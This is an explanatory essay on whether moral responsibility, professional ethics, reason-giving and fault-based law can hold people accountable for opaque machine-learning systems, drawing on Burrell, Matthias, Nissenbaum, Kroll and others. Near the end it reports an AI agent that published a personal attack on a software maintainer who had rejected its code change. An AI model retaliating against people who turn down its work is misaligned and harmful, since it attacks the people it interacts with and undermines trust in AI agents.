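# Whether traditional ethics and accountability can govern opaque machine-learning systems

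## What makes a learned system opaque, and what accountability asks of people

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To build a program that judges loan applications, engineers choose a general mathematical form, called a model, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs fit a large collection of past cases. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output, and engineers do not write down the steps of the judgement. Banks use such models to score borrowers, hospitals use them to read scans, and the language models behind today's chatbots are trained by the same kind of procedure on a much larger scale.

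Nobody writes a learned model's weights by hand, and a person who reads them usually learns little about why the model gave a particular output. A system is opaque to a person who cannot find out how or why it produced what it did. This is more than a technical problem because people have to answer for what these systems do. Philosophers, professional bodies and courts mostly assign responsibility to people who knew what they were doing, had control over it and can give reasons for it. People disagree about whether this approach can continue when the decisive knowledge is in the weights, and the disagreement is hard to follow without a fairly exact idea of both opacity and accountability.

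### Rules and weights

Unlike a learned system, the older program MYCIN used rules that people had written. Researchers at Stanford built it in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections, and they wrote its medical knowledge as several hundred separate rules. A typical one, Rule 36, is that if an organism stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and is anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. A microbiologist can read that rule and disagree with it without ever having programmed.

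Edward Shortliffe, who led the work on MYCIN, added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language Lisp to help with debugging. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the group later realised at its weekly meetings that the same rule in English would give a physician a partial justification for the question on the screen. Readable rules also made errors traceable. In *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980), a draft chapter on a companion program named TEIRESIAS, an expert notices something wrong with the organisms that MYCIN has identified, uses the explanation facilities to find the fault, and adds a new rule. As Cardiff University describes the method, the expert only has to supply the knowledge missing from the program that makes his diagnosis different in this case, rather than everything he knows about staph infections.

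A readable rule gives only part of a justification. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* points out that MYCIN's rules compress underlying models of disease, so anyone who wants to know why a rule holds has to consult those models. The team that built GUIDON, a tutoring program based on MYCIN's rules, were surprised by how little the rule-by-rule explanations helped students. The rules did, however, let an expert identify which stored statement was wrong, and a programmer could then change it without changing the others.

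A trained model has nothing comparable. Suppose a hospital trains a neural network, a model made of layers of simple connected units, to identify organisms from laboratory records. The network may well learn to associate anaerobic rods with *Bacteroides*, but that association will be spread across many weights, each of which also affects other identifications. When the network gets a case wrong, there is no rule 36 to delete. Its developer will usually collect more examples, train it again, and test whether the error has gone. This may fix the error, but retraining changes many weights together, so the developer learns that the outputs have improved without necessarily learning what was wrong.

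### Burrell's three forms of opacity

People who complain that an algorithm is a "black box" can mean quite different things. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three of these meanings in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), a paper about systems that rank and classify. Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* (2019) lists spam filtering, card fraud detection, news trends and credit scoring as uses of such systems.

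Some opacity is deliberate. A company hides its method from competitors or from people who would game it, and a government agency may do the same to protect itself. The obvious remedy is disclosure, either to the public or to an auditor who keeps the trade secret. Other opacity comes from technical illiteracy. Reading code is a specialised skill, so publishing a program does not help most of the people it affects. The remedy here is education, or experts who read the code on the public's behalf.

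Burrell's remaining form of opacity is specific to machine learning. It arises from a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions at once and the way people reason and interpret meaning. Neither disclosure nor training in programming will remove it. Other possible responses are to use a simpler model, test the system systematically from the outside, or avoid machine learning where reasons matter most.

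These forms of opacity often occur together. COMPAS is a program that American courts have used to estimate whether an offender will commit further crimes. *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan, 2022) describes it as opaque both because its maker will not disclose the algorithm and because the algorithm relies on machine learning. If that is right, a defendant who won a court order for disclosure might receive a table of numbers that does not explain the estimate.

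Burrell's spam filter shows what such a table is like. It is about as simple as learned models get. The filter has a dictionary of 1,899 words. It turns each e-mail into a list of 1,899 entries, with a one for every dictionary word that appears and a zero for every word that does not. Training gives each word a single weight, and the filter adds up the weights of the words present:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₈₉₉x₁₈₉₉

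Here each x is the one or zero for a word, each w is that word's weight, and b is a constant. If the score passes a threshold, the e-mail goes to the spam folder.

Anyone can read the filter's weights. "Our" has a weight of 0.500810 and "click" has 0.464474, so an e-mail that contains both starts with nearly a full point towards spam. "Nigeria" has a weight of -0.001861, so it has almost no effect and slightly favours letting the message through, although a person who knows the old fraud in which a stranger from Nigeria offers a share of a fortune would notice that word first.

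Burrell ran a scam e-mail through the filter, which classified it as spam. When she removed the mention of money and the word "please", the filter let the e-mail through.

The whole sum is a complete and correct explanation of why the filter marked the original e-mail as spam, but no one would accept it as a reason. A shorter explanation is that the e-mail mentioned money and contained the word "please". This is true in the sense that the verdict would have been different without those words. But politeness is no evidence of fraud, and plenty of honest letters mention money. Removing some other handful of words with large weights might also have changed the verdict, so these words can't be singled out as the reason. A human reader would say that a stranger is promising riches to get at the recipient's savings. Nothing in the filter corresponds to that thought. Each weight reflects how a word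 figured in the training e-mails alongside the other 1,898, and the verdict depends only on the total.

All this is true even of a model that fits on a few printed pages. In the spam filter, "please" at least pushes the result in the same direction by the same amount every time. In a neural network, the effect of one word depends on the other words, because the layers between input and output repeatedly combine them. Such a network can also have billions of weights. Researchers now have methods for looking inside these networks, and how long this kind of opacity lasts depends partly on how well those methods work.

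### Opaque to whom, and for how long

Opacity in all these cases is relative to somebody. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defined it this way for scientific simulations, before the present wave of machine learning. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that matter to knowledge of the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know all of them, given the kind of creature the person is. Humphreys thought that most computer simulations are opaque in this stronger sense, because the computations are so fast and complex that no person or group could in practice follow them.

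People can disagree about what counts as a relevant element under this definition. One mathematician needs a step in a proof that another considers trivial, and philosophers have long disagreed over whether users of a scientific instrument must know what happens between its input and its display in order to rely on it. Opacity can also end. Humphreys granted that it would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now only simulate.

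Burrell's spam filter is hardly opaque, on a strict reading of this definition, to someone who has the list of weights. That person knows every element of the computation and could do the sum by hand, but would still not understand the verdict. Beisbart later proposed a definition that fits this case better, on which a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* also treats opacity as a matter of degree. On this view, MYCIN is somewhat opaque because its rules omit their medical grounds, the spam filter is more opaque, and a large neural network is much more opaque still, with no sharp line between them.

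In *Deep opacity in AI*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2025) distinguishes shallow, standard and deep opacity by who lacks the knowledge and whether they could get it. Shallow opacity affects only the people subject to a decision. For example, a bank may tell an applicant only that "the system has decided", although the bank could find out the reasons. Müller regards this as a matter of power. Shallow opacity covers two of the kinds Burrell describes, secrecy and technical illiteracy, because in both someone else could supply the answer.

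Under standard opacity, experts do not understand the system either. This is the usual "black box", and it corresponds roughly to Burrell's mismatch. In an earlier survey, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) writes that an expert typically will not know how the system identified a pattern, or even what the pattern is.

Deep opacity is opacity that no expert could remove. Müller's case for it is more about data than networks. Suppose a hospital wants to release patient records and promise that they are anonymous. Its analysts can establish what a particular method reveals about a particular dataset, but not what some future method will reveal or what will emerge when somebody combines the records with another dataset. Researchers have repeatedly identified individuals in databases that the publishers thought were anonymous. Patients who consent to the release therefore cannot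 know the main implications of what they are agreeing to. This uncertainty about what data may later reveal does not support the claim that nobody will ever understand how a neural network works.

Müller also thinks opacity troubles people because they want decisions to be justified. A rejected applicant who asks "why?" wants to know what would justify the output as well as what caused it, and she wants that justification from people rather than the machine. For Müller, the aim is for the people who use a system to be able to explain the decisions they based on it.

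### Accountability as a relation

The word "accountability" goes back to literal accounts. In 1085 William I of England required landholders to render a count of what they possessed. In modern politics it has become a term of praise that can mean openness, fairness, efficiency or simply good government, which makes it nearly useless for deciding whether anyone is accountable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, which can have consequences for the actor.

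The forum might be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. It need not employ the actor or have assigned the actor's task, since courts and professional associations also hold people to account who were never their agents. Consequences range from fines and criminal penalties to public embarrassment, and a body other than the forum may impose them. In many countries, an ombudsman cannot punish anyone but can still be very effective in getting redress. Bovens insists that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. One of his examples is Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, who came before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice over allegations of nepotism and corruption, and whose public standing collapsed in the process.

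On this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability. A bank that published every weight in its credit model would be transparent, but it would be accountable only if some particular body could question it about the model, judge its answers and enforce that judgement. Accountability in this sense also applies to past conduct, so consulting the public before buying the model may be an excellent idea, but it is not a form of accountability.

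Most of this still applies when the conduct involves an opaque model. A bank that buys a model from its developer, the organisation that built it, and puts it to use is the model's deployer. The bank is an actor, and a regulator can summon, question and fine it as before. The duty to explain and justify is harder to meet. The bank can say why it chose this model, how it tested it and which employees check the results, but it may be unable to say why the model gave one applicant a low score. Bovens's definition requires an account of the actor's *conduct*, and whether the bank can give one depends largely on whether that means choosing and supervising the model or refusing that applicant.

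### Knowledge and control

Accountability is a social arrangement, and people can be accountable for things that were not their fault, as when a minister resigns over a subordinate's mistake. An agent is morally responsible for something when others can fairly praise or blame her for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lays out the two conditions philosophers usually set for moral responsibility. The control condition is that the person acted with an adequate degree of freedom, and the epistemic condition is that she was aware of what she was doing.

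In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. For John to be to blame, he plausibly has to be aware of four things: that he is starting a treadmill with Mary on it; that this is wrong, or at least that it has the features that make it wrong; that somebody may get hurt; and that he could do something else. If he thought the button was a light switch, he has an excuse.

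Each item on that list has its critics. Some philosophers hold that John must have foreseen a broken arm, others that it is enough if he foresaw some injury, and many speak of what he could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not he did. Most of them do not require strict knowledge. A man who poisons his wife with arsenic from a notoriously dishonest chemist is no less guilty because he had no good grounds for believing it was arsenic. The list also does not require John to understand the treadmill's motor. The awareness at issue is of the act and its possible consequences, and a mechanism's opacity matters to blame to the extent that it keeps people from that awareness.

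Ignorance excuses only if it is not itself blameworthy. John may have thrown away the instruction booklet or ignored a warning sign above the button. Most philosophers agree that in such a case his blame for the ignorance extends to the injury, but they disagree about how far back to trace it. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that John is to blame for his ignorance only if he knew, when he threw away the booklet, that he was doing wrong and what might follow. If he was ignorant then too, the same test applies to that earlier ignorance, and very often he will turn out not to be to blame at all. Their opponents think it is enough that he could and should have found out. The two sides would reach quite different conclusions about a hospital that adopts a diagnostic model without testing it on its own patients, sincerely believing it safe.

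Most philosophers treat control as distinct from knowledge, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* record that some consider knowledge a part of control. The difference matters in practice for a doctor who can overrule a model at any moment but cannot tell when it is wrong. Andreas Matthias had such conditions for responsibility in mind when he argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, a class of harms for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

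### The traditional frameworks

The phrase "traditional frameworks" covers four practices: moral responsibility, professional ethics, official reason-giving and fault-based law. They rely on knowledge, control and reasons to different degrees, so opacity may not affect them equally.

Professional ethics works through codes of conduct, which associations of doctors, teachers or engineers write and their supervisory bodies enforce. The forum's members have the same training as the actor and can judge whether she acted as a competent colleague would have. A physician who follows a model's recommendation will have to convince her peers that relying on it was sound practice.

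Official reason-giving is the duty of judges and public authorities to give reasons for their decisions. Which reasons are adequate depends heavily on the setting, as two of Sullivan's cases show. In the first, a judge relies on COMPAS to refuse parole and explains that people from the prisoner's postal district reoffend at a high rate. The prisoner can fairly reply that what his neighbours do is irrelevant. In the second, a doctor relies on a hypothetical cancer model, as secret and complex as COMPAS, to offer a patient extra screening, and explains that people from the same district fall ill more often because it lies on an old contaminated site. Here the statistical reason seems entirely acceptable. Although the two models are equally opaque, the patient is content with a statistical pattern, while the prisoner is owed reasons that concern him as an individual.

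Legal liability does not always require fault, but fault-based law makes a penalty or a duty to compensate depend on what someone intended, believed or ought to have known. Müller's example is the South African runner Oscar Pistorius, who in 2013 shot his girlfriend through a closed bathroom door and said he had taken her for a burglar. A court first convicted him of culpable homicide, on the ground of negligence. A later decision replaced this with murder, on the ground that he had meant to kill whoever was behind the door. The argument was over his state of mind and what he should have realised, since nobody disputed that he had fired the gun. When a model causes harm, the corresponding questions are what its developer or deployer knew about it, and what a careful organisation in the same position would have found out before using it.

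## The case that opacity defeats traditional responsibility

The Pistorius trial turned on what one man knew and intended. When a learning machine does harm, a court might question everyone who built, sold and used it and find that none of them knew enough, or controlled enough, to be responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that this will happen more and more often. His argument has been influential, especially in the debate over autonomous weapons, and it runs roughly as follows:

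1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, either the manufacturer or the operator has this control.
3. When a machine learns, neither of them can predict or prevent what it does in a particular case.
4. Society will not give up machines that learn.
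5. So there will be a growing class of harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

For ordinary machines, responsibility depends on the operating manual. An operator who follows it accepts responsibility for what the machine does in normal use, while the manufacturer is responsible for defects. The same division applies to a candle, which people know how to use without a written manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

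Even so, some accidents are nobody's fault. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody would blame the technician, and society absorbs the loss through taxes or insurance. He thinks learning machines will make such accidents much more common.

One of his examples is an office elevator that learns from the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator changed its own settings after installation, so nobody at the company could have predicted this wait. The manufacturer may even be able to prove mathematically that the elevator will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting time, but that would not have prevented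 the executive's wait.

Another example is a system that learned to identify lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. Matthias supposes that it will be used in poor rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted that it would sometimes report cancer in a healthy patient, who may suffer considerable fear and expense. But it seems unjust to blame the designers if everyone knew the system's limits beforehand, because they chose the less harmful kind of error. The clinic uses the system because it has no human expert, so it cannot have one check every diagnosis.

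### From coder to creator

Matthias describes the loss of control as gradual. At first, the programmer is a coder who writes every statement herself. She can inspect the program at any time and explain how it works, and any error in it is hers. With an expert system such as MYCIN, she no longer knows in what order the program will search its rules, but she can still read a rule and correct it.

With a neural network, the developer no longer has rules, only a large table of weights. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from the results of its actions, also removes the line between training and use. If a conference occupies the 34th floor for a week, a good elevator should learn to keep idle cars waiting there, and should stop when the conference ends. It can learn this only by trying things, some of which will be mistakes. Its designer has to permit those mistakes,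 because without them the elevator would stop learning.

Genetic programming reduces the designer's control further. Simulated evolution produces many candidate programs and keeps the ones that do best, so a machine writes even the program's text. Finally, an autonomous agent acts where its designer can't see it, and she may not hear of a fault until it is too late to intervene. Matthias describes the designer at this point as a creator of "software organisms".

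Opacity enters at the stage of neural networks. Matthias says that we cannot look at the information stored in a network and, "even more importantly", that we cannot see what information is missing from it. He doesn't explain why the missing information matters more, but the comparison with MYCIN suggests a reason. A physician who read through MYCIN's rules could notice that none of them covered a certain organism, and would know not to rely on the program for it. If a network's training examples never included that organism, inspecting the network won't reveal the gap, and the network may assign a sample of it to one of the organisms it was trained on. Testing will reveal the omission only if somebody thinks to include that organism, so a developer may fail to warn of a weakness because she doesn't know it exists.

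He thinks test results do not fill the gap either. Even if 97 per cent of elevators operate within one per cent of their best performance, errors are still possible, so he says the figure is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". He is right that we can't tell from the figure who should answer for the executive's wait, but it may still help us judge whether installing the elevator was reasonable. That question matters more to those who would judge opaque systems by their tested reliability.

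### How much control responsibility needs

Much of the argument depends on what "control" means. People are often responsible for outcomes that they could not have predicted one by one. A brewery that knows one bottle in ten thousand will burst is still responsible for selling them, even though it can't say which one will. Matthias's conclusion would follow easily if a person had to foresee the exact harm, as some philosophers say of John and the treadmill. But if it is enough to foresee harm of that general kind, a manufacturer who knows its elevator learns by making mistakes can foresee some long waits.

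The candle example supports the same conclusion. Suppose the elevator's manual states that it will occasionally strand someone while it adapts to the building. Long waits are then part of its normal operation, and by Matthias's own rule the building's owner accepted responsibility for them when he switched it on. He knew that somebody would be stranded, even if he didn't know it would be this executive on this day, and that ignorance is a poor excuse for anyone who decides where to use a machine he knows will sometimes fail.

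Matthias concedes something close to this in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators if the manual does not properly advertise their dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. But the concession weakens much of his conclusion. If the manufacturer gives a proper warning, the owner accepts a known risk, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is answerable for the omission. Either way, someone is answerable for the executive's lost afternoon, though perhaps only for the decision to sell or install the elevator.

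The programmer of the lung-cancer system, by contrast, does not need an excuse, because he preferred false alarms to missed cancers and can defend that preference. Matthias says in another note that society has decided to use a risky technology here because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. A healthy patient who is diagnosed with cancer has been harmed, and perhaps someone should compensate them, but it doesn't follow that anyone did wrong. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people frequently conflate responsibility with liability.

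His claim that society will not give up learning machines is also too sweeping. He lists planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis as tasks that no simple, verifiable program can do. But a tower could run its elevators on a fixed program with only slightly longer waits for its tenants. A clinic without a pathologist has a much better reason to accept an unpredictable machine. In either place, we can fairly ask whoever chooses to use one why they did.

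The argument is strongest where nobody could have warned of the behaviour. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that experiments with its own way of walking. It discovers that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. Sony would have known that the robot's walk would change, but perhaps not that it would start to gallop. One might reply that a careful company would have limited the speed of any robot that experiments around children. But Matthias's point about missing information gets stronger as the behaviour gets further from anything a careful company would have tested. At some point the company can't be blamed for not knowing, and there is a real gap in responsibility.

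How many harms fall into that gap depends on how much testing a careful developer must do. Engineers have worked this out for bridges and buildings. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) observes that lawyers are now debating whether anyone can do the same for AI.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias a "fatalist" who presents the gap as new and intractable. They think he describes only one of at least four gaps, the culpability gap, where culpability means deserving blame.

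Large bureaucracies and corporations created gaps in responsibility long before anyone trained a neural network, but opacity worsens these gaps by making it harder for any one person to foresee or control the result. A crash of an automated car may involve the driver, the manufacturer, separate suppliers of the digital systems and the machine learning, other drivers whose trips provided data, and agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Several of them may have contributed to an avoidable crash, yet each may have a legitimate excuse because none could reasonably have foreseen it. When people can regularly escape blame, they have less reason to prevent harm. Victims are also less likely to get compensation, and their anger may settle on a scapegoat.

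Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "moral accountability" to mean the ordinary expectation that people can explain why they did something when others ask, whether or not they are being accused of anything. A patient may ask his doctor why she thinks he is ill, and if her diagnosis came from a deep-learning system, neither she nor the system's designers can fully explain it, even if none of them has done anything wrong. The two philosophers worry that people who work with such systems may become less able and less willing to reflect on what they are doing and discuss it with others.

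Bovens described public accountability as a relationship between an official and a forum. Welfare case workers used to meet the citizens whose claims they decided, and they had considerable discretion. Digital systems have moved much of that discretion to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and whose work the public seldom sees. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks has described contractors for American states who could not or would not disclose why their systems for allocating welfare benefits had failed. Agencies also pass data to one another, so a citizen with an error in her file may not know whom to ask about it.

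The gap in active responsibility arises when the people who design or use a system do not see their obligation to prevent future harm, or see it but cannot fulfil it. One example is a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her product benefits the public and that its effects on privacy are not her business. Another is a soldier who knows that international law governs his new AI-based weapon but has too little training to use it lawfully or cannot resist pressure from his superiors.

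This account is fuller than Matthias's, but opaque models play a smaller part in it. They explain most of the doctor's difficulty and some of the trouble over the car. A welfare agency whose software used only readable rules could lose its public accountability just as easily if a contractor wrote the rules and refused to show them. Understanding every weight in her product would not make the manager more concerned about privacy.

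### Barriers old and new

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described several of these problems in 1996, when people still wrote most software rule by rule. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she held that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. She identified four barriers to establishing this when computers are involved. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, examines how machine learning has affected each barrier.

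The first barrier is the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to find whose fault caused the harm. Machine learning adds more contributors. One group defines the task and collects the data, another chooses the type of model, and others train many versions, compare them and monitor the one that goes into service. Smaller companies often begin with a general-purpose model trained by a large company, so they also rely on the work of people they have never met. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem, a much milder view than the claim that control has been lost.

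Another barrier, which Nissenbaum called "ownership without liability", is that software companies claim strong property rights in their products while disclaiming responsibility for them. These disclaimers used to appear in the licence inside the box and now appear in the terms of service. Makers of machine-learning systems also cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. They may blame the user when an automated system is involved in an accident, as Cooper and colleagues say has happened with Tesla's Autopilot.

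In the 1990s a programmer could excuse an error as a bug of the kind every large program contains. Better debugging tools weakened that excuse, because an error that a tool would have caught now looks like negligence. The excuse is much more plausible for a statistical model. Every useful model makes some errors, and developers distrust one that scores 100 per cent, since it has probably fitted its training examples too closely and will do badly on new ones.

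Suppose engineers build a tumour detector that is 94 per cent accurate, both in testing and in hospitals. It will misclassify about 60 of every 1,000 patients, and when one of them complains, the engineers can say that the system is performing exactly as they promised. Cooper and colleagues see this as an instance of Nissenbaum's remaining barrier, the computer as scapegoat. The margin of error looks like a fixed property of the machine, although it results from decisions that people made. If the patient rejects this answer, the engineers can call her case a bug, and if she objects to that, they can go back to the margin of error. They can also blame chance. Merely changing the order of the training examples can alter how well a tumour detector performs, and developers often attribute such differences to the randomness of the method.

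Matthias also denied that a success rate settles who is responsible, but he concluded that nobody is responsible for the remaining errors. Cooper and colleagues conclude that someone should answer for them, and the example supports their view. Although nobody chose which 60 patients would get a wrong result, somebody decided that 60 errors in 1,000 were acceptable, and probably also how many of those should be missed tumours and how many false alarms. The programmer of the lung-cancer system made a choice of this kind deliberately.

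Some evidence suggests that these barriers can be lowered. Many researchers treated discrimination by algorithms as a fault and developed training methods to correct for it, rather than dismissing it as a bug or as the unavoidable result of data that reflect a biased past. Developers now have to explain an error that they might once have called inevitable. Where so many people contributed to a harm that blame still cannot be assigned, Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, under which whoever is best placed to prevent the harm must compensate victims without proof of fault.

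### Principles without a profession

Professional ethics faces a separate difficulty because it depends on there being a profession. By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published principles for developing AI ethically, and many of these closely resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. A European Commission expert group, for example, proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that such principles work in medicine because doctors have other things that AI developers lack.

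Doctors all aim at the patient's health and have fiduciary duties to put the patient's interests first. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. A company that sells a sentencing tool owes its main duties to its shareholders, and the defendants whose sentences depend on the tool are not its customers.

Doctors also have a long record of good and bad practice to draw on, much of it developed in response to scandals in their own profession. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazis' experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in American research, above all the Tuskegee study of syphilis. The codes of ethics of the main computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, are short and theoretical and contain little specific advice.

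Mittelstadt argues that opacity makes it hard to say what a good developer would have done. A doctor often sees what her treatment does, but a developer may never learn how a decision about training data affected people years later. No single person fully understands the system or can predict its behaviour, and failures can rarely be traced to one person's action. A profession develops its standards by finding out which practices lead to which results, so developers who can't connect the two have little basis for theirs.

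Medicine also has ways of turning principles into decisions. Ethics committees and licensing boards have spent decades on difficult cases, so a doctor seldom has to work out from first principles what respect for autonomy requires. Developers have to interpret a word like "fairness" largely by themselves, even though people with different political views disagree about what it means. Researchers have devised methods for building values into a design, but they have mostly tried them in universities, without the pressure to release a product quickly.

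Finally, medicine can enforce its standards by taking away a negligent doctor's licence. A programmer whom the ACM expels can keep working, because most countries don't require programmers to have a licence. Codes without sanctions do not seem to do much. One study found that the ACM's code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of research on professional conduct found that the mere existence of a code made no discernible difference, and that codes had an effect only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the same comparison with medicine and asks on whom anyone would impose the standards.

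Medicine faces commercial pressures too, since hospitals have to watch their budgets and private companies develop many new drugs. Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops these pressures from overriding the patient's interests. This is a good argument, but it implies that much of what he admires in medicine comes from legislation, and legislators could do something similar for AI. The European Union has since passed its AI Act. Mittelstadt proposes that governments begin by licensing developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, and that ethicists pay more attention to companies and less to individual engineers. He is arguing against reliance on principles alone, and most of the deficiencies he lists would remain if every model were perfectly transparent.

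### Unaccountability as a property of the arrangement

More recently, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that reform cannot always help, because some failures of accountability are built into the way people, systems and institutions fit together. They call this "constitutive AI unaccountability". They object that earlier research, including the work on Nissenbaum's barriers, treats failures of accountability as obstacles that better standards and audits could remove.

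They see being accountable as a status, like being a company director. An institution's rules have to create the position of director and confer it on someone able to fill it; being good at business is not enough. In the same way, institutions make an actor accountable expecting that it can answer to a forum in Bovens's sense. If an arrangement contains no such actor, there is nobody to hold to account.

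To find out when this happens, Nguyen and colleagues searched a database of academic papers for work on AI or algorithms that used words such as "unaccountable". They screened 472 results, followed up citations, and kept 15 papers. They then returned to 27 interviews with AI professionals from their broader project on accountability. Thirteen interviewees had technical jobs, seven were legal specialists, and seven worked on AI's place in society. The researchers sorted passages from the papers and interviews into 20 conditions, grouped in nine categories. They also recorded where a source described one category as producing or worsening another, and kept the eight links supported by at least three passages.

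The conditions include opaque models, supply chains in which each company can point to another, formal responsibility without the authority to intervene, and executives who describe AI as too complex to govern. Some of these conditions reinforce others; for instance, commercial secrecy makes a system more opaque, and an opaque system is harder to oversee as it changes. Nguyen and colleagues think some organisations keep themselves unaccountable because it suits them. In support, they cite Joshua Kroll's reply that inscrutability persists because of power rather than any limit of computation.

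Opacity was the most frequent condition in the academics' papers, with 54 passages, but it appeared in only 16 passages from the interviews with professionals. Unclear or conflicting rules accounted for 38 interview passages. Another 20 concerned people who had no contact with the standards for their own work, a condition that did not appear in the papers. The sample is too small to show how common each problem is, and the researchers do not use the counts that way. But the counts do suggest that for people who build and study these systems, the rules, which a regulator can rewrite or publicise, are at least as much of a problem as opacity.

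Nguyen and colleagues turned each condition into a question and applied the resulting 20 questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that uses a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular Python programming library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent had a human-seeming identity on GitHub, a blog and X, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. About a quarter of the comments the maintainer saw took the agent's side.

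The researchers detected 17 of the 20 conditions in this case, but that number is less alarming than it looks. Three of the questions are, in effect, whether the system is a legal person, whether it resembles a natural person, and whether it can understand or experience consequences. A pocket calculator would fail all three. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system and relied on three public sources. Nobody could explain why the agent wrote the attack, but the maintainer had no one to hold to account mainly because the agent's operator was anonymous. Requiring operators to register their agents would have helped him more than explaining the model's weights.

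The claim that some accountability is unachievable "regardless of effort" also means only that no effort will succeed under the present arrangement. Nguyen and colleagues place their conditions on a continuum. Some need only existing measures, such as a clear allocation of responsibility within a company. Most would require new rules, a different liability regime or different commercial incentives. These changes are possible in principle, but those who profit from the present arrangement will resist them. Accountability is impossible under any arrangement only at the far end, where the candidate is the AI system itself, which cannot experience punishment or remorse. For such cases, they suggest making people liable regardless of fault or restricting where anyone may use the system.

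## The case that existing responsibility is enough

Somebody decided that each of Matthias's learning machines was good enough to use. An engineer chose what the elevator should optimise, and a clinic chose to have software read its biopsies. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that people are responsible for decisions like these, and that we can examine the decisions whether or not anybody can interpret the weights. He thinks critics who call a system inscrutable make a category error by looking for reasons in the mechanism, when the reasons belong to the people who designed, tested and deployed the system.

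### The judgement that a system is fit for use

Anyone who puts a system to work believes, at least vaguely, that it will do the job, and other people can ask for the grounds for that belief, good or bad. Even if a bank can't explain why its model gave one applicant a low score, people chose to predict missed payments, selected the past loans for training, and approved the system after looking at the test results. A regulator can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, and how the bank knows that the system meets the requirements in daily use. If the bank can't answer, it chose the system badly, and a better theory of neural networks would not excuse that choice.

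Kroll calls this intensional understanding, a term he borrows from logic. An intensional definition of a collection gives a rule, such as "the even numbers between one and nine", while an extensional definition lists the members (2, 4, 6 and 8). Understanding a system intensionally means knowing its goals, its requirements and how its builders tried to meet them. Extensional understanding comes from measuring the system's inputs, outputs and effects on people.

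Aircraft designers show how much the intensional kind can achieve. They begin with properties that must always hold, such as that the pilot's controls move the plane's control surfaces. From this they conclude that the plane needs several actuators, so that the controls still work if one fails. Builders of safety-critical software also write an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended. The expert can challenge its argument without following every calculation the software makes. Most software has no such document. Kroll complains that the popular "agile" methods, in which developers release early and improve the product in quick cycles, give outsiders few chances to review what the product is supposed to do.

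Design records are also hard for outsiders to get, and designers can be wrong about what will happen in use, so Kroll wants measurement as well. His example is an audit by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. He accepts that such an audit may never uncover a system's mechanism. In this case the design explained the disparity. It followed mathematically from different arrest rates and people's choice to require that a given score mean the same level of risk for everyone, when they could have chosen another requirement.

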